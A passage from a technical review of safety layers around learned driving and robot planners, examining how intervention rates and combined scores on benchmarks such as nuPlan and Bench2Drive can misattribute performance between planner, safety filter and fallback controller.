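Some researchers leave out the penalty and rely on the layer's effect on task performance. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (*FAITH*, 2026) trained networks for a simulated car and a humanoid robot with a learned safety filter in place, rewarding them only for the task. When they trained the car's network without the filter and added it afterwards, the reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%. They suggest that a network that hasn't adapted to the filter proposes more unsafe actions,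 but don't report how often the filter intervened.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in four-legged robots. The robots play a touchdown game in which a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots trained with the filter won 76.5% of their simulated games. Adding the same filter to networks that had trained without it raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed the share of wins by at most 7.4 points. In some situations these networks kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened frequently and disrupted their play. Again, there are no published intervention rates.

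Training with a layer can also raise the override rate. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a teacher network override a learner during highway lane changes. They warn that frequent intervention may make the learner depend too much on the outside controller. Zhang and colleagues show that, with a perfect filter, training for the task alone can reach the best reward possible for any safe planner. But this result applies to the network and filter together, so the network may still depend on the filter. If the filter turns two different proposals into the same braking, a network that brakes by itself and one that always accelerates towards the obstacle earn the same reward.

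Whether a network learns to avoid interventions or to rely on them probably depends on how much an intervention hurts its performance. In the touchdown game, an override can lose the game. On the drone task, the replacement layer executed a random safe action, often a poor one for the task, whereas projection executed the nearest safe action. With the first learning signal, which has no penalty, networks trained with replacement had clearly fewer interventions than those trained with projection. The shrinking safe set is one explanation, and another may be that projected actions hurt performance less. By the same reasoning, a driving network would have little incentive to improve if its fallback were comfortable and kept the car moving.

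The network also learns behaviour specific to the layer it is trained with. In the queue example, a planner trained with the layer that assumes 8 m/s² could learn to brake 17 metres from the obstacle and never trigger an intervention. The same planner would trigger one at every queue with the layer that assumes 4 m/s².

### Does a lower rate mean a better planner?

A lower rate is good evidence of a better planner when the layer, its settings and the traffic situations stay the same, and the car makes as much progress as before. Krasowski and colleagues report that lower intervention rates often came with higher reward. The language models that Lin and colleagues trained on highway recordings are another example.

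Even with the same layer, though, the ranking of two planners can depend on the traffic. Cao and colleagues repeated their test with a second driving policy that imitates human drivers and changes lanes. Its intervention rate was higher than the first policy's with both layers, at 167.7 versus 96.3 per 1,000 kilometres with the worst-case layer and 80.5 versus 51.0 with the policy-aware one. The second policy also had more collisions in the aggressive simulated traffic.

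Cao and colleagues then weighted each run by how likely its traffic would be in ordinary driving. After this weighting, with the worst-case layer, the lane-changing policy had 2.2 collisions per million kilometres and the simpler policy had 4.1. They attribute the difference to the lane-changing policy choosing emptier lanes. They did not weight the intervention rates, so the simpler policy looks better on the published rates even though it would have had more collisions in ordinary traffic.

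Loosening the layer is the easiest way to lower the rate without changing the planner. In the maze, allowing filter B to accept 20% of hazardous actions instead of 0.2% would cut its refusals of safe actions from 28% to 4%. Zhang and colleagues loosened a conventional filter in steps on a humanoid robot that had to stay out of a protected area. The robot's reward rose by 13% between the strictest and the loosest setting, while the share of safe runs fell from 99.95% to 94.8%. A team that looked only at the reward and the number of interventions would probably have preferred the loosest setting.

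A timid planner also lowers the rate. If the car in the queue example approached at 8 metres per second, the strict layer would require a gap of only 10.4 metres and would allow braking to start at 22 metres. The planner would have no interventions, but the approach would take about 70% longer. A planner that kept to 13.9 metres per second and braked at 3.5 m/s² from 30 metres would also have a rate of zero, but it would drive much better and lose hardly any time.

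Timid behavior can be much more extreme than driving slowly. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly strict check can leave a network with only trivial safe actions, such as standing at the side of the road forever. In a test with real robots, Wu and colleagues had a network defend a line against a human attacker ten times. It failed every time to hold the attacker off until time ran out. It committed no safety violations, but only because it moved passively across the field, so a safety layer would have had little to correct.

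The rate can also fall during training because the layer changes along with the planner. Huang and colleagues let the teacher take over when a measure of immediate risk, based on the time gap to nearby vehicles, exceeds a threshold. They adjust the threshold as the learner's recent record improves, so that the teacher steps in less. This sensibly gives the learner more freedom, but a falling intervention rate then reflects both better driving and a looser rule.

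Finally, a layer can influence the planner's choice before the planner makes it. In a second drone design, Zongo and Wei gave the network the worst-case positions as input and executed whatever it chose. Averaged over all levels of position error, near misses fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulation run. With accurate positions, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08 because the network reacted to dangers that did not exist. The layer changed how the drones flew in both cases, but the intervention rate was zero because the drones always executed the network's choice.

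## When interventions are frequent, whose driving is being measured?

A driving score recorded with a safety layer switched on measures the planner, the layer and the fallback controller together. If the layer intervened in very few test runs, the planner would have scored almost the same alone. If it intervened in most of them, the score puts no useful upper or lower limit on how well the planner would drive alone.

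### Why the score belongs to the combination

The argument has four steps:

1. When the layer intervenes, the vehicle executes an action that the planner did not propose.
2. That action changes where the vehicle is and how other road users react, so it affects the situations that follow.
3. A driving score depends only on what the vehicle did.
4. After an intervention, the score therefore depends on the layer and the fallback as well as on the planner.

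The third step holds for the usual measures, such as collisions, progress and comfort, but not for a score that deducts points for interventions. Suppose a planner fails to brake for a stopped lorry. The layer stops the car, the lorry drives off two seconds later, and the planner drives on to the destination. The run has no collision, full progress and a short delay, which is nearly the same result as if the planner had braked by itself.

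Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give a formula for the combination when the layer uses replacement. The planner is a rule π that gives each action a probability in each situation, and the fallback is another such rule, μ. The vehicle then follows

π′(a|s) = π(a|s) × A(s, a) + μ(a|s) × w(s)

A(s, a) is 1 if the layer accepts action a in situation s and 0 if it rejects it, and w(s) is the probability that the planner proposes a rejected action. Suppose a network proposes accelerating with probability 0.7 and holding its speed with probability 0.3, the layer rejects accelerating, and the fallback always brakes. The car then holds its speed with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.7.

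Suppose a second network splits the 0.7 between accelerating gently and accelerating as hard as it can, and the layer rejects both. The car drives exactly as before. The formula includes how often the planner's proposals fail the check but not how bad they are, so two planners that differ only in their rejected proposals get identical scores.

If the safety layer never intervenes, the score measures the planner's driving, and if it always intervenes, the score measures the fallback's. Between these extremes, the score usually depends less on the planner as the fallback drives more. But it can still depend mostly on the planner if the fallback drives long, quiet stretches in which any controller would do the same thing and the planner handles every difficult moment.

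### How far apart the two scores can be

The share of runs with an intervention limits how much the safety layer can change the average score. Suppose we simulate the same runs with and without the layer, using the same random seeds (the numbers that fix every random choice in the simulation). Both versions of a run are identical until the first intervention, so a run without interventions gets the same score either way.

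Let xᵢ be the planner's score alone in run i and yᵢ its score with the layer, both between 0 and 1. Runs without an intervention add nothing to the difference, and each of the m other runs adds at most 1:

|mean(y) − mean(x)| ≤ (|y₁ − x₁| + … + |y_M − x_M|) / M ≤ m / M = p

If the layer intervened in 20 of 100 runs and the average score was 0.90, the planner's own average is between 0.70 and 1.

Individual run scores give a narrower range. Suppose the 80 runs without an intervention averaged 0.95. They contribute 0.76 to the planner's own average, and the other 20 can add between 0 and 0.20, so that average is between 0.76 and 0.96. Only simulating those 20 runs again without the safety layer could give the exact figure.

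The bound requires a simulator that produces the same run every time. The bound fails if the safety check uses up random numbers meant for the traffic or delays the car's reactions, because even runs without an intervention can then differ. It also requires p to include every kind of change, including small throttle adjustments.

Many papers publish only r, the share of steps altered. Every affected run contains at least one altered step, so with T steps per run

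p ≤ rT

For runs of 150 steps, which is about the length of a scenario in the *Mosaic* test on nuPlan, this gives:

| Share of steps altered | Largest possible difference in average score | Share of runs affected if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 0.75 | 53% |
| 1% | No limit (rT = 1.5) | 78% |

At 1% the bound gives no information, because two scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. *Mosaic*'s rejection rate of 0.37% for the learned planner gives a bound of 0.55, which is too loose to be much use.

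Longer runs make the problem worse. *AutoAgent0* timed its safety layer on 12 simulated routes of about 1,000 steps each. The layer searches for a recovery manoeuvre when none of the planner's proposals passes the check. These searches occurred only 0.56 times per 100 steps, but on 11 of the 12 routes. On routes of this length, the bound is 0.1 or lower only if the layer alters at most one step in 10,000.

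If p is low, the planner would have scored about the same alone, but a high p does not show that the score is due to the fallback. Showing that in the same way would require runs in which the fallback drove from start to finish, since only those must match a run by the fallback alone, and such runs are rare.

### A related theorem about training

Wagener and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. In their setting, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per step. The most that a run can earn is 1/(1 − γ). They compare the planner's expected total reward without a layer, V, with its expected total in a modified task, Ṽ, where the run ends at the first intervention with a penalty c:

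c × P ≤ V − Ṽ ≤ (c + 1/(1 − γ)) × P

P is the probability that the planner triggers an intervention, with later interventions counting for less.

With no penalty (c = 0), the planner's own total is between Ṽ and Ṽ + P/(1 − γ). The total with the layer is in the same range, because the two runs are identical until the first intervention and the rewards after it have the same limits. The two totals therefore differ by at most P/(1 − γ). Dividing this limit by the largest possible total gives P, the same bound as before, now with discounting.

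The paper's main theorem concerns a planner that learns with the layer on and then drives without it. In training, the network receives a reward of −1 at the first intervention and nothing afterwards, so it gets no credit for the fallback's driving. If training comes within ε of the best possible result on this modified task, the network's total reward without the layer falls short of any comparison planner's by at most

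2P\* / (1 − γ) + ε

where P\* is the probability that the comparison planner would trigger an intervention. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. If the best planner would trigger an intervention with a probability of 5%, the trained one gives up at most 10 points plus ε.

A network can have a clean record under a safety layer and still be unsafe without it, as one experiment by Wagener and colleagues shows. A simulated two-legged runner earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. When the layer used a simple rule for intervening, the runner never left that range during training, but the trained networks consistently did once the layer was off. The researchers think the rule probably rejected every available action in some situations, leaving the network no acceptable action to learn. Networks trained with a rule that looked several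 steps ahead stayed safe without the layer.

### Planners that ignore traffic

Pek put the same verified layer around three planners in simulated scenes based on recorded city traffic. The ordinary planner avoided the most likely movements of other road users. The traffic-blind planner was identical except that it ignored other road users. The sampling planner avoided the same movements as the ordinary planner and chose from a limited set of candidate trajectories.

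In a left turn, the safety layer stopped the car before the junction whichever of the three planners was in use. The traffic-blind planner had accelerated harder towards its target speed of 8 m/s, so the fail-safe trajectories had to brake at up to 6 m/s². With that planner, the car still completed the turn after standing for less than two seconds.

In another scene, a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crossing. The layer at first slowed the car with all three planners, because none of them yet predicted that the pedestrian would cross. From the fifth planning cycle, the ordinary and sampling planners reacted without it, but the traffic-blind planner needed what Pek calls "permanent guidance" from fail-safe trajectories. Yet the car averaged 6.36 metres per second with the traffic-blind planner and 6.09 with the ordinary one.

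Comparing collisions and average speed would therefore have put the traffic-blind planner slightly ahead in this scene. Counting fail-safe trajectories or measuring harsh braking at the junction would have revealed that it was not responding to traffic.

Pek and Althoff's foam-car test used a deliberately bad planner for a similar purpose, to show that the car stays safe when engineers change the planner or use machine learning. The car could physically follow every trajectory the planner produced, so only the safety layer could keep the car from driving them.

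These tests are strong evidence for the layer, but for the same reason a collision-free record is no evidence of the planner's quality if a good planner and a terrible one would both finish without a collision. SafetyNet's collisions stayed close to zero even with poorly trained planners, which suggests that this can also happen when the layer has no safety proof.

Passengers' opinions can also reflect the safety layer. In a BMW driving simulator, 31 people experienced five dangerous motorway scenes, each with and without Pek's layer supervising an adaptive cruise control system. They felt significantly safer with the layer in four scenes and rated the ride as significantly more comfortable in three. The supervised version also received information about vehicles cutting in that the unsupervised version lacked. That information may explain some of the improvement, but the cruise control system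 doesn't explain any of it, because it was the same in both versions.

### Weaker planners gain the most

*AutoAgent0* allows a comparison of several neural planners with and without the same safety layer. The layer has its own detector for other road users, a rule-based check, and a vision-language model that suggests manoeuvres such as reversing or passing an obstacle. On the 200 routes of Fail2Drive, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar ones, the results were:

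| Planner | Driving score alone | Driving score with the layer | Routes completed successfully alone | Routes completed successfully with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.8 | 68.8 | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 63.4% | 83.4% |
| BridgeDrive | 86.8 | 88.7 | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| Gap between best and worst | 41.0 | 19.9 | 53.0 points | 21.3 points |

The safety layer roughly halved the gap in driving score. On NavSafe-∞, a more photorealistic benchmark, it cut the gap between the best and worst of three planners from 20.5 points to 6.8.

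We should expect some narrowing of the gaps between planners' scores because a strong planner has fewer points left to gain. The layer recovered about 40% of the points that UniAD and SparseDriveV2 had lost, but only 14% of those BridgeDrive had lost. The planners' ranking did not change on either benchmark, so the scores still reflected something about the planners. But a gap of a few points between two planners with the layer on could correspond to a much larger gap without it.

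Part of UniAD's gain also comes from the layer's detector, which is adapted from BridgeDrive, a rival planner that uses lidar as well as cameras. UniAD uses only cameras, so with the layer on, a car driven by UniAD can stop for a pedestrian that UniAD did not detect.

The published intervention rates give very different impressions of how much the safety layer intervened. On a sample of 34 routes with SparseDriveV2, the layer rejected the selected trajectory in 1.1% of steps. Over the full benchmark, it started a recovery 20.3 times per kilometre, about once every 50 metres. When braking was the only available response, the rate was 54.2 per kilometre.

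Neither figure includes the layer's influence on which of the accepted trajectories the car follows. SparseDriveV2 sends the layer its 30 highest-ranked trajectories, and the layer uses its own score to choose among those it accepts. The car can therefore follow a trajectory that the planner ranked twentieth without the layer recording a rejection.

### One planner with seven different layers

The developers of *AutoAgent0* also tested SparseDriveV2 with six other layers, on 160 of the routes:

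| Layer | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| Brakes when the RSS distance is too short | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| Adjusts speed along the planned path | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| Adjusts speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3% |
| Brakes when the planner's own scores suggest uncertainty | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| Language model chooses whether and where to stop | 51.0 | 48.8% |
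| The same, with *AutoAgent0*'s manoeuvres | 62.6 | 61.3% |
| *AutoAgent0* | 80.7 | 83.8% |

The planner, SparseDriveV2, was the same in every row, but its success rate ranged from 46.3% to 83.8%. Six of the seven safety layers lowered it. In one example, the layer that adjusts speed braked for an obstacle and then left the car standing until time ran out. Either figure alone would mislead a reader about SparseDriveV2, since 46.3% understates its performance and 83.8% overstates it.

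The comparison probably favours *AutoAgent0*, because its developers built or adapted the other layers themselves and ran each route only once. Any such bias would matter for choosing a layer, but less for attribution, since the spread in scores shows how much the choice of layer can change a planner's score.

### A benchmark that steers for the network

Software outside a safety layer can also replace a network's steering. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard software sometimes does this. Most networks tested on this benchmark output a path, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and braking. The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about four metres along the network's path and another towards the next target point on the navigation route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is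 smaller or the car is far off its intended course.

The rule is meant to smooth the steering on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios it replaced the network's steering in more than half of frames. Suppose the network steers 12 degrees left to avoid a parked van while the route continues almost straight, at 2 degrees. The controller then steers 2 degrees, towards the van. In other situations the rule corrects a network that is drifting off the road, which hides the drift.

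Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed this rule and retested two well-known networks, UniAD and VAD, on a ten-route subset of the benchmark. They also tested a baseline that ignores all sensors, drives at 5 metres per second and steers towards the next target point:

| Driver | Driving score, standard controller | Driving score, network's own steering |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
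| Baseline without sensors | 48.57 | Not applicable |

UniAD scored one point higher than VAD with the standard controller, and both scored within five points of a driver that cannot see. When the two planners used their own steering, UniAD scored 33 points lower than VAD, and UniAD's share of successful routes fell from 30% to zero.

Ten routes are a small sample, and a 30% success rate means only three successful routes. On all 220 routes, after the researchers had also changed how the benchmark supplies target points, VAD still led UniAD, 46.18 to 37.58, but by a much smaller margin. Of the eight models they examined, only these two use the standard controller, so the problem does not affect results for the others, such as TransFuser v6.

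The standard controller supports the same argument, because a comparison of the two networks under it would have rested partly on steering that neither had proposed. It is not a safety layer, though, because it never checks whether a proposal is dangerous, and a log of safety interventions would not include its substitutions.

### Rare interventions that matter and frequent ones that don't

A planner can be dangerous even if the safety layer rarely intervenes. Suppose that on every route of 1,000 steps, the planner steers towards one parked van, and the layer gets the car past it by altering five steps. The layer alters only 0.5% of steps, but without it the car would crash on every route. Because the layer affects 100% of runs, the bound correctly allows for any difference in score.

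Even a low share of runs with interventions can be misleading when the score measures rare events. Suppose the layer intervenes in 10 of 1,000 runs, each 150 metres long, and every intervention prevents a collision. The bound is 0.01, and an average driving score would hardly change without the layer. But the planner alone would have crashed 10 times in 150 kilometres, or once every 15 kilometres. To show from such a test that a planner crashes in fewer than one run in 10,000, engineers would need either interventions rarer than that or evidence that nearly all the interventions were unjustified.

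Conversely, frequent interventions may barely change the average score. If a layer affects a share p of runs and changes no run's score by more than d, the average changes by at most p × d. A layer that trims the throttle in every run but changes each score by at most 0.02 changes the average by at most 0.02. Bench2Drive's controller may be an example, since VAD scored the same with and without it, though Aghajanzadeh and colleagues do not report how often it replaced VAD's steering.

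A log doesn't contain d. A small correction can make the car miss a green light or a gap in traffic and change the rest of the run, so the size of a correction is a poor guide to its effect on the score.

### Fallbacks that stay close to the proposal

Many safety layers do not discard the planner's proposal completely. With projection, masking and SafetyNet's choice of the closest alternative, the executed action still depends on the planner's output, so counting such a step as the fallback's driving understates the planner's influence.

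How much of a planner's proposal reaches the vehicle depends on the situation. In the earlier cruise-control example, projection would reduce both the 0.5 and 3 m/s² proposals to 0.3 m/s², removing the difference between the two planners. If the planners also steered differently and the layer changed only the acceleration, the difference in steering would remain.

A layer that preserves part of the planner's proposal does not necessarily produce a score closer to the planner's own. A layer that adjusted only the speed of SparseDriveV2 kept the planner's path but lowered the success rate by 15 points, while a layer that could also change the steering lowered it by less than 8. When interventions stay close to the proposal, it is therefore worth recording what they changed, but the combined score still doesn't measure the planner.

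### When only the combination matters

The combined score is the right one for judging whether a particular robotaxi is safe, because its passengers depend on the whole system. The planner's own ability matters when engineers want to compare planners or pair one with a different safety layer. It also matters when the safety layer fails, for example because the road is more slippery than the layer's model assumes.

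Suppose the layer misses 1% of dangerous situations. Without the layer, planner A mishandles half of all dangerous situations and planner B mishandles 1%. In a test where the layer happens to work every time, neither planner has a collision. In 10,000 dangerous situations on the road, the layer would miss about 100, and planner A would have about 50 collisions while planner B would have about one.

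This calculation assumes that the layer and the planner fail independently. If they use the same perception software, both miss any obstacle that the software misses, and planner B would do worse than the calculation suggests.

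## Which tests separate the planner's contribution from the fallback's?

Four runs on the same scenarios separate the two contributions: the planner alone, the planner with the safety layer, a trivial planner with the same layer, and the fallback controller alone. Another test, branching, restarts the simulator at each intervention and executes the rejected proposal. The fallback-alone run matters most when the fallback drives well. On nuPlan in 2023, a simple rule-based planner drove better than every learned planner in the comparison.

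### The four runs

To test the planner alone, engineers switch the layer off and let the vehicle execute every proposal. They also have to switch off any safety rules inside the planner, which are easy to overlook. As published, both planners in *Mosaic* brake automatically if they predict a collision within two seconds while the car is moving at less than 5 metres per second, so a run of either one without changes includes a small safety layer.

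The run with the safety layer on gives the combined score that most papers report. It needs the same scenarios, random seeds, simulated traffic and scoring rules as the other runs, because a difference in any of these could also change the score.

The trivial planner holds its lane at a constant speed and ignores other road users. With the layer on, all of the car's reactions to traffic come from the layer and its fallback, so a real planner should score clearly higher. Such a planner scores above zero even without a layer. On nuPlan, one that drives straight ahead at a constant speed, without even following the lane, scored 0.32 out of 1 when the other vehicles followed their recordings and 0.37 when they reacted (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*).

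In the fallback-alone run, the fallback controller drives every scenario from start to finish. This works only for a fallback that can drive, because an emergency stop leaves the car standing, and nuPlan scores a car zero if it covers less than a fifth of the human driver's distance. For a layer that can only brake, the trivial planner with the layer on is the more useful comparison.

### An invented example

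The following scores are invented. Each is an average over many runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Trivial | Not tested | 0.82 |

The strong planner outscores the weak one by 0.40 without the safety layer but by only 0.04 with it, because the layer adds 0.08 to the strong planner's score and 0.44 to the weak one's. The weak planner with the layer also scores higher than the strong planner without it, so readers could easily rank the two in the wrong order if one team published the weak planner's score with a layer and another published the strong planner's score without one.

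Replacing the weak planner with the trivial one lowers the score by only 0.02, and replacing the strong one lowers it by 0.06. A car whose planner ignores traffic can therefore achieve nearly all of the weak planner's 0.84. The weak planner's score of 0.40 without the layer would still matter if the layer failed.

The conclusion also depends on how well the fallback drives alone. If it scores 0.60, all three planners improve on it. If it scores 0.86, the car would do better without the weak planner, and the strong planner adds only 0.02.

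Differences this small need many runs. If the difference between two planners' scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 from run to run, its average over M runs has a standard error of 0.3/√M. For a gap to be at least twice its standard error,

M ≥ (0.6 / gap)²

That gives 225 runs for the gap of 0.04 and 900 for the gap of 0.02, compared with three for the gap of 0.40 without the layer. The standard deviation would probably be smaller with the layer on, since the planners would behave more alike, but the number of runs needed would still rise steeply.

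### Why the fallback needs a run of its own

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared rule-based and learned planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, a set that researchers now call Val14. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Type | Other vehicles follow the recording | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|---|
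| UrbanDriver | Learned | 45 | 44 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 57 | 54 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | Rule-based | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 93 | 92 |

IDM, a formula more than twenty years old, sets the car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that *Mosaic* later adopted, builds on IDM by generating 15 trajectories, which combine five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep their speed and direction, and executes the best one. If even that trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

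Suppose a team builds a safety layer around PlanCNN with PDM-Closed as its fallback, and the combined system scores 85 in reactive traffic. That is 13 points better than PlanCNN alone but 7 points worse than PDM-Closed alone, so the car would drive better without PlanCNN.

PDM-Hybrid, a system by the same researchers, can score well with little contribution from its neural network. It combines PDM-Closed with a network that adjusts the planned positions, and a preliminary version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. The network changes only positions more than two seconds ahead, but nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives as it would with PDM-Closed and gets the same closed-loop scores. The network helped in the challenge because one third of the result depended on predicting the human driver's path, where it raised the score from 44 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues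 let the network adjust the first two seconds as well, the score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

The 2023 result is limited because PDM-Closed chooses its trajectory with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own score. PDM-Closed also relies on a detailed map and accurate positions for other road users, and it never changes lanes. Karnchanachari and colleagues add that IDM may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, because a similar model controls the other vehicles.

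How well a cautious fallback scores also depends on how heavily the benchmark penalises slow driving. The formula for nuPlan appears in Dauner and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*:

score = m × (5T + 5P + 4L + 2C) / 16

Here m is 0 after a serious failure, such as hitting another vehicle, and 1 if nothing goes wrong. T stands for time to collision, P for progress relative to the human driver, L for keeping to the speed limit and C for comfort, each between 0 and 1. A car that covers half the human's distance and is otherwise perfect scores (5 + 2.5 + 4 + 2)/16, or 0.84, so a slow fallback can score almost as well as a competent planner on nuPlan.

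CARLA benchmarks can be much harsher. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of scoring the same Bench2Drive routes. One multiplies the score by 0.7 for each slow-driving violation, and the other reports speed separately and allows more time. The network Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second.

### Rule-based and learned planners on nuPlan in 2025 and 2026

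Learned planners have since improved a lot. The table compares recent results on Val14 with PDM-Closed. "Refinement" means hand-written rules process or select the network's trajectories before the car executes one.

| Planner | Type | Other vehicles follow the recording | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Lattice planner | Rule-based | 90.0 | 90.4 |
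| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| GRID-Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.6 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | Not reported | 93.8 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned and rule-based | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| FlowDrive\* | Learned and rule-based | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| *Mosaic* | Learned and rule-based | 95.6 | 94.2 |

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) implements sixteen textbook methods, including the lattice planner, which samples smooth curves around the route and picks the best-scoring one that avoids a collision. *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains its network to give more weight to risky and complicated scenes.

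When the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, the five learned planners in the table are within 3 points of PDM-Closed. When the others react, three of the five are 7 to 10 points behind it. The other two, CaRL and GIGAFLOW, were trained mainly with reinforcement learning. GIGAFLOW trained entirely in simulation, without human recordings, and is the only one of the five to beat PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. The three highest scores in the first column belong to systems that combine a network with rules.

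The planner in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026), which takes passengers' wishes into account, shows the same pattern. It scores 93.0 against recorded traffic, slightly above PDM-Closed, but only 84.1 in reactive traffic.

Refinement can also account for most of a planner's score. According to Yang and colleagues, the network GameFormer scores 13.3 against recorded traffic without refinement, while *MDG* (2025) lists it at 79.9 in its usual form, which includes refinement. PLUTO, a stronger network, scores 88.9 without refinement, and *LAP* (2025) lists it at 93.2 with it. Refinement therefore shrinks the gap between the two networks from 75.6 points to about 13, roughly a sixth of its original size. The two systems use different refinement methods, so this is only a rough counterpart to the invented example. With refinement, GameFormer scores about 4 points more than IDM, which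 scores 75.6.

Small differences between learned planners may come from how each team ran the comparison. Yang and colleagues ran another network, Flow Planner, themselves and got 79.9 in reactive traffic, 2.7 points below GRID-Planner. But *G2DP* (2026) lists Flow Planner at 83.3, which would put it slightly ahead of GRID-Planner. A team that takes its control runs from other papers can therefore introduce an error as large as the effect it is measuring.

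### How the traffic model changes the ranking

The standing of PDM-Closed depends partly on the traffic model. In *nuPlan-R*, a neural network controls the vehicles that interact most with the car, instead of IDM. The researchers tested the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on a random set of scenarios and on a set of difficult ones, Test14-hard:

| Driver | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
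|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On the random scenarios, PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner falls from 8.4 points to 2.2. On the hard ones, PDM-Closed goes from 6.4 points ahead to 8.4 behind. The low scores for recorded human driving in IDM traffic suggest that the IDM vehicles often cause trouble that human drivers would not.

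Neither set of results is neutral. The learned traffic matches recorded traffic more closely, for example in how near vehicles come to colliding. But it may favor Diffusion Planner, just as IDM traffic may favor IDM, because both the traffic model and the planner are diffusion networks, which generate motion by gradually removing noise. Look also notes that researchers built Test14-hard from scenarios in which PDM-Closed does badly. Look's lattice planner scored 79.3 there in IDM traffic, 4 points more than PDM-Closed, so the weakness does not extend to all rule-based planners.

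### Swapping the planner behind the same perception

nuPlan gives planners accurate positions for other road users, but on the road a fallback has to rely on what the car's perception software detects. Its nuPlan score may therefore overstate how well it would drive there. Look addressed this by keeping the perception part of the camera-based network UniAD and replacing only its planner. The test used 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator.

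Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the other seven scored lower. The best one scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. It searches for a path the car can physically follow and then optimises the motion along it.

UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner was responsible for those crashes. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be the perception, the planning or a situation that neither could escape. Running the textbook planner with the simulator's true positions would help separate these causes, but Look did not do so.

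The textbook planner also started more slowly than UniAD's, but caution alone probably doesn't explain its advantage. Look found that the advantage was 14.6 points in scenarios where the two planners drove at about the same speed, and only 4.0 points where the textbook planner was much slower. The same speed comparison would help with any fallback-alone run, because a cautious fallback can score points just by reaching a hazard late.

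### Branching at interventions

The four runs compare average scores, but they do not show which interventions prevented a collision. Branching tests each one separately:

1. At the moment of an intervention, save the state of the simulation, including every road user's position and speed, the random seeds and anything the planner has stored from earlier steps.
2. Let the original run continue with the intervention.
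3. Restart from the saved state with the layer switched off, so that the car executes the planner's proposal.
4. Check whether a collision follows within a fixed time, such as eight seconds.

If only the branch ends in a collision, the intervention prevented a collision in that simulator. If neither run does, the intervention was unnecessary there. If only the original run does, the intervention may have caused the collision.

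The safety layer should stay off for the whole branch. A planner makes a new proposal several times a second and may correct its own mistake in the next one. If the layer came back on after a single proposal, it could usually brake a fraction of a second later, so almost every intervention would look unnecessary.

Branching also finds failures that the planner-alone run misses. If the layer intervenes five times in one run, a planner driving alone may crash at the first of these points and never reach the other four. But a planner driving alone may also get into situations that the layer would have prevented, and no branch includes those situations.

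Restarting a simulator exactly is difficult. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) presents a dataset of branches in CARLA that compares an expert program's normal driving at each decision point with twelve alternatives (accelerating, braking, steering left or steering right, each at three strengths). Each alternative lasted 2.5 seconds before the expert took over again.

Khanzada and colleagues replayed each route from the beginning with the same settings instead of restoring a saved state, and checked that the car's position, speed and controls matched until the decision point. Of 24,116 attempted runs, 7,878 passed these and other quality checks. They do not claim to measure exact causal effects, because hidden parts of the simulation could still differ. Their branches end with an expert taking over, whereas a test of a safety layer should let the learned planner keep driving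 from the situation its own proposal creates.

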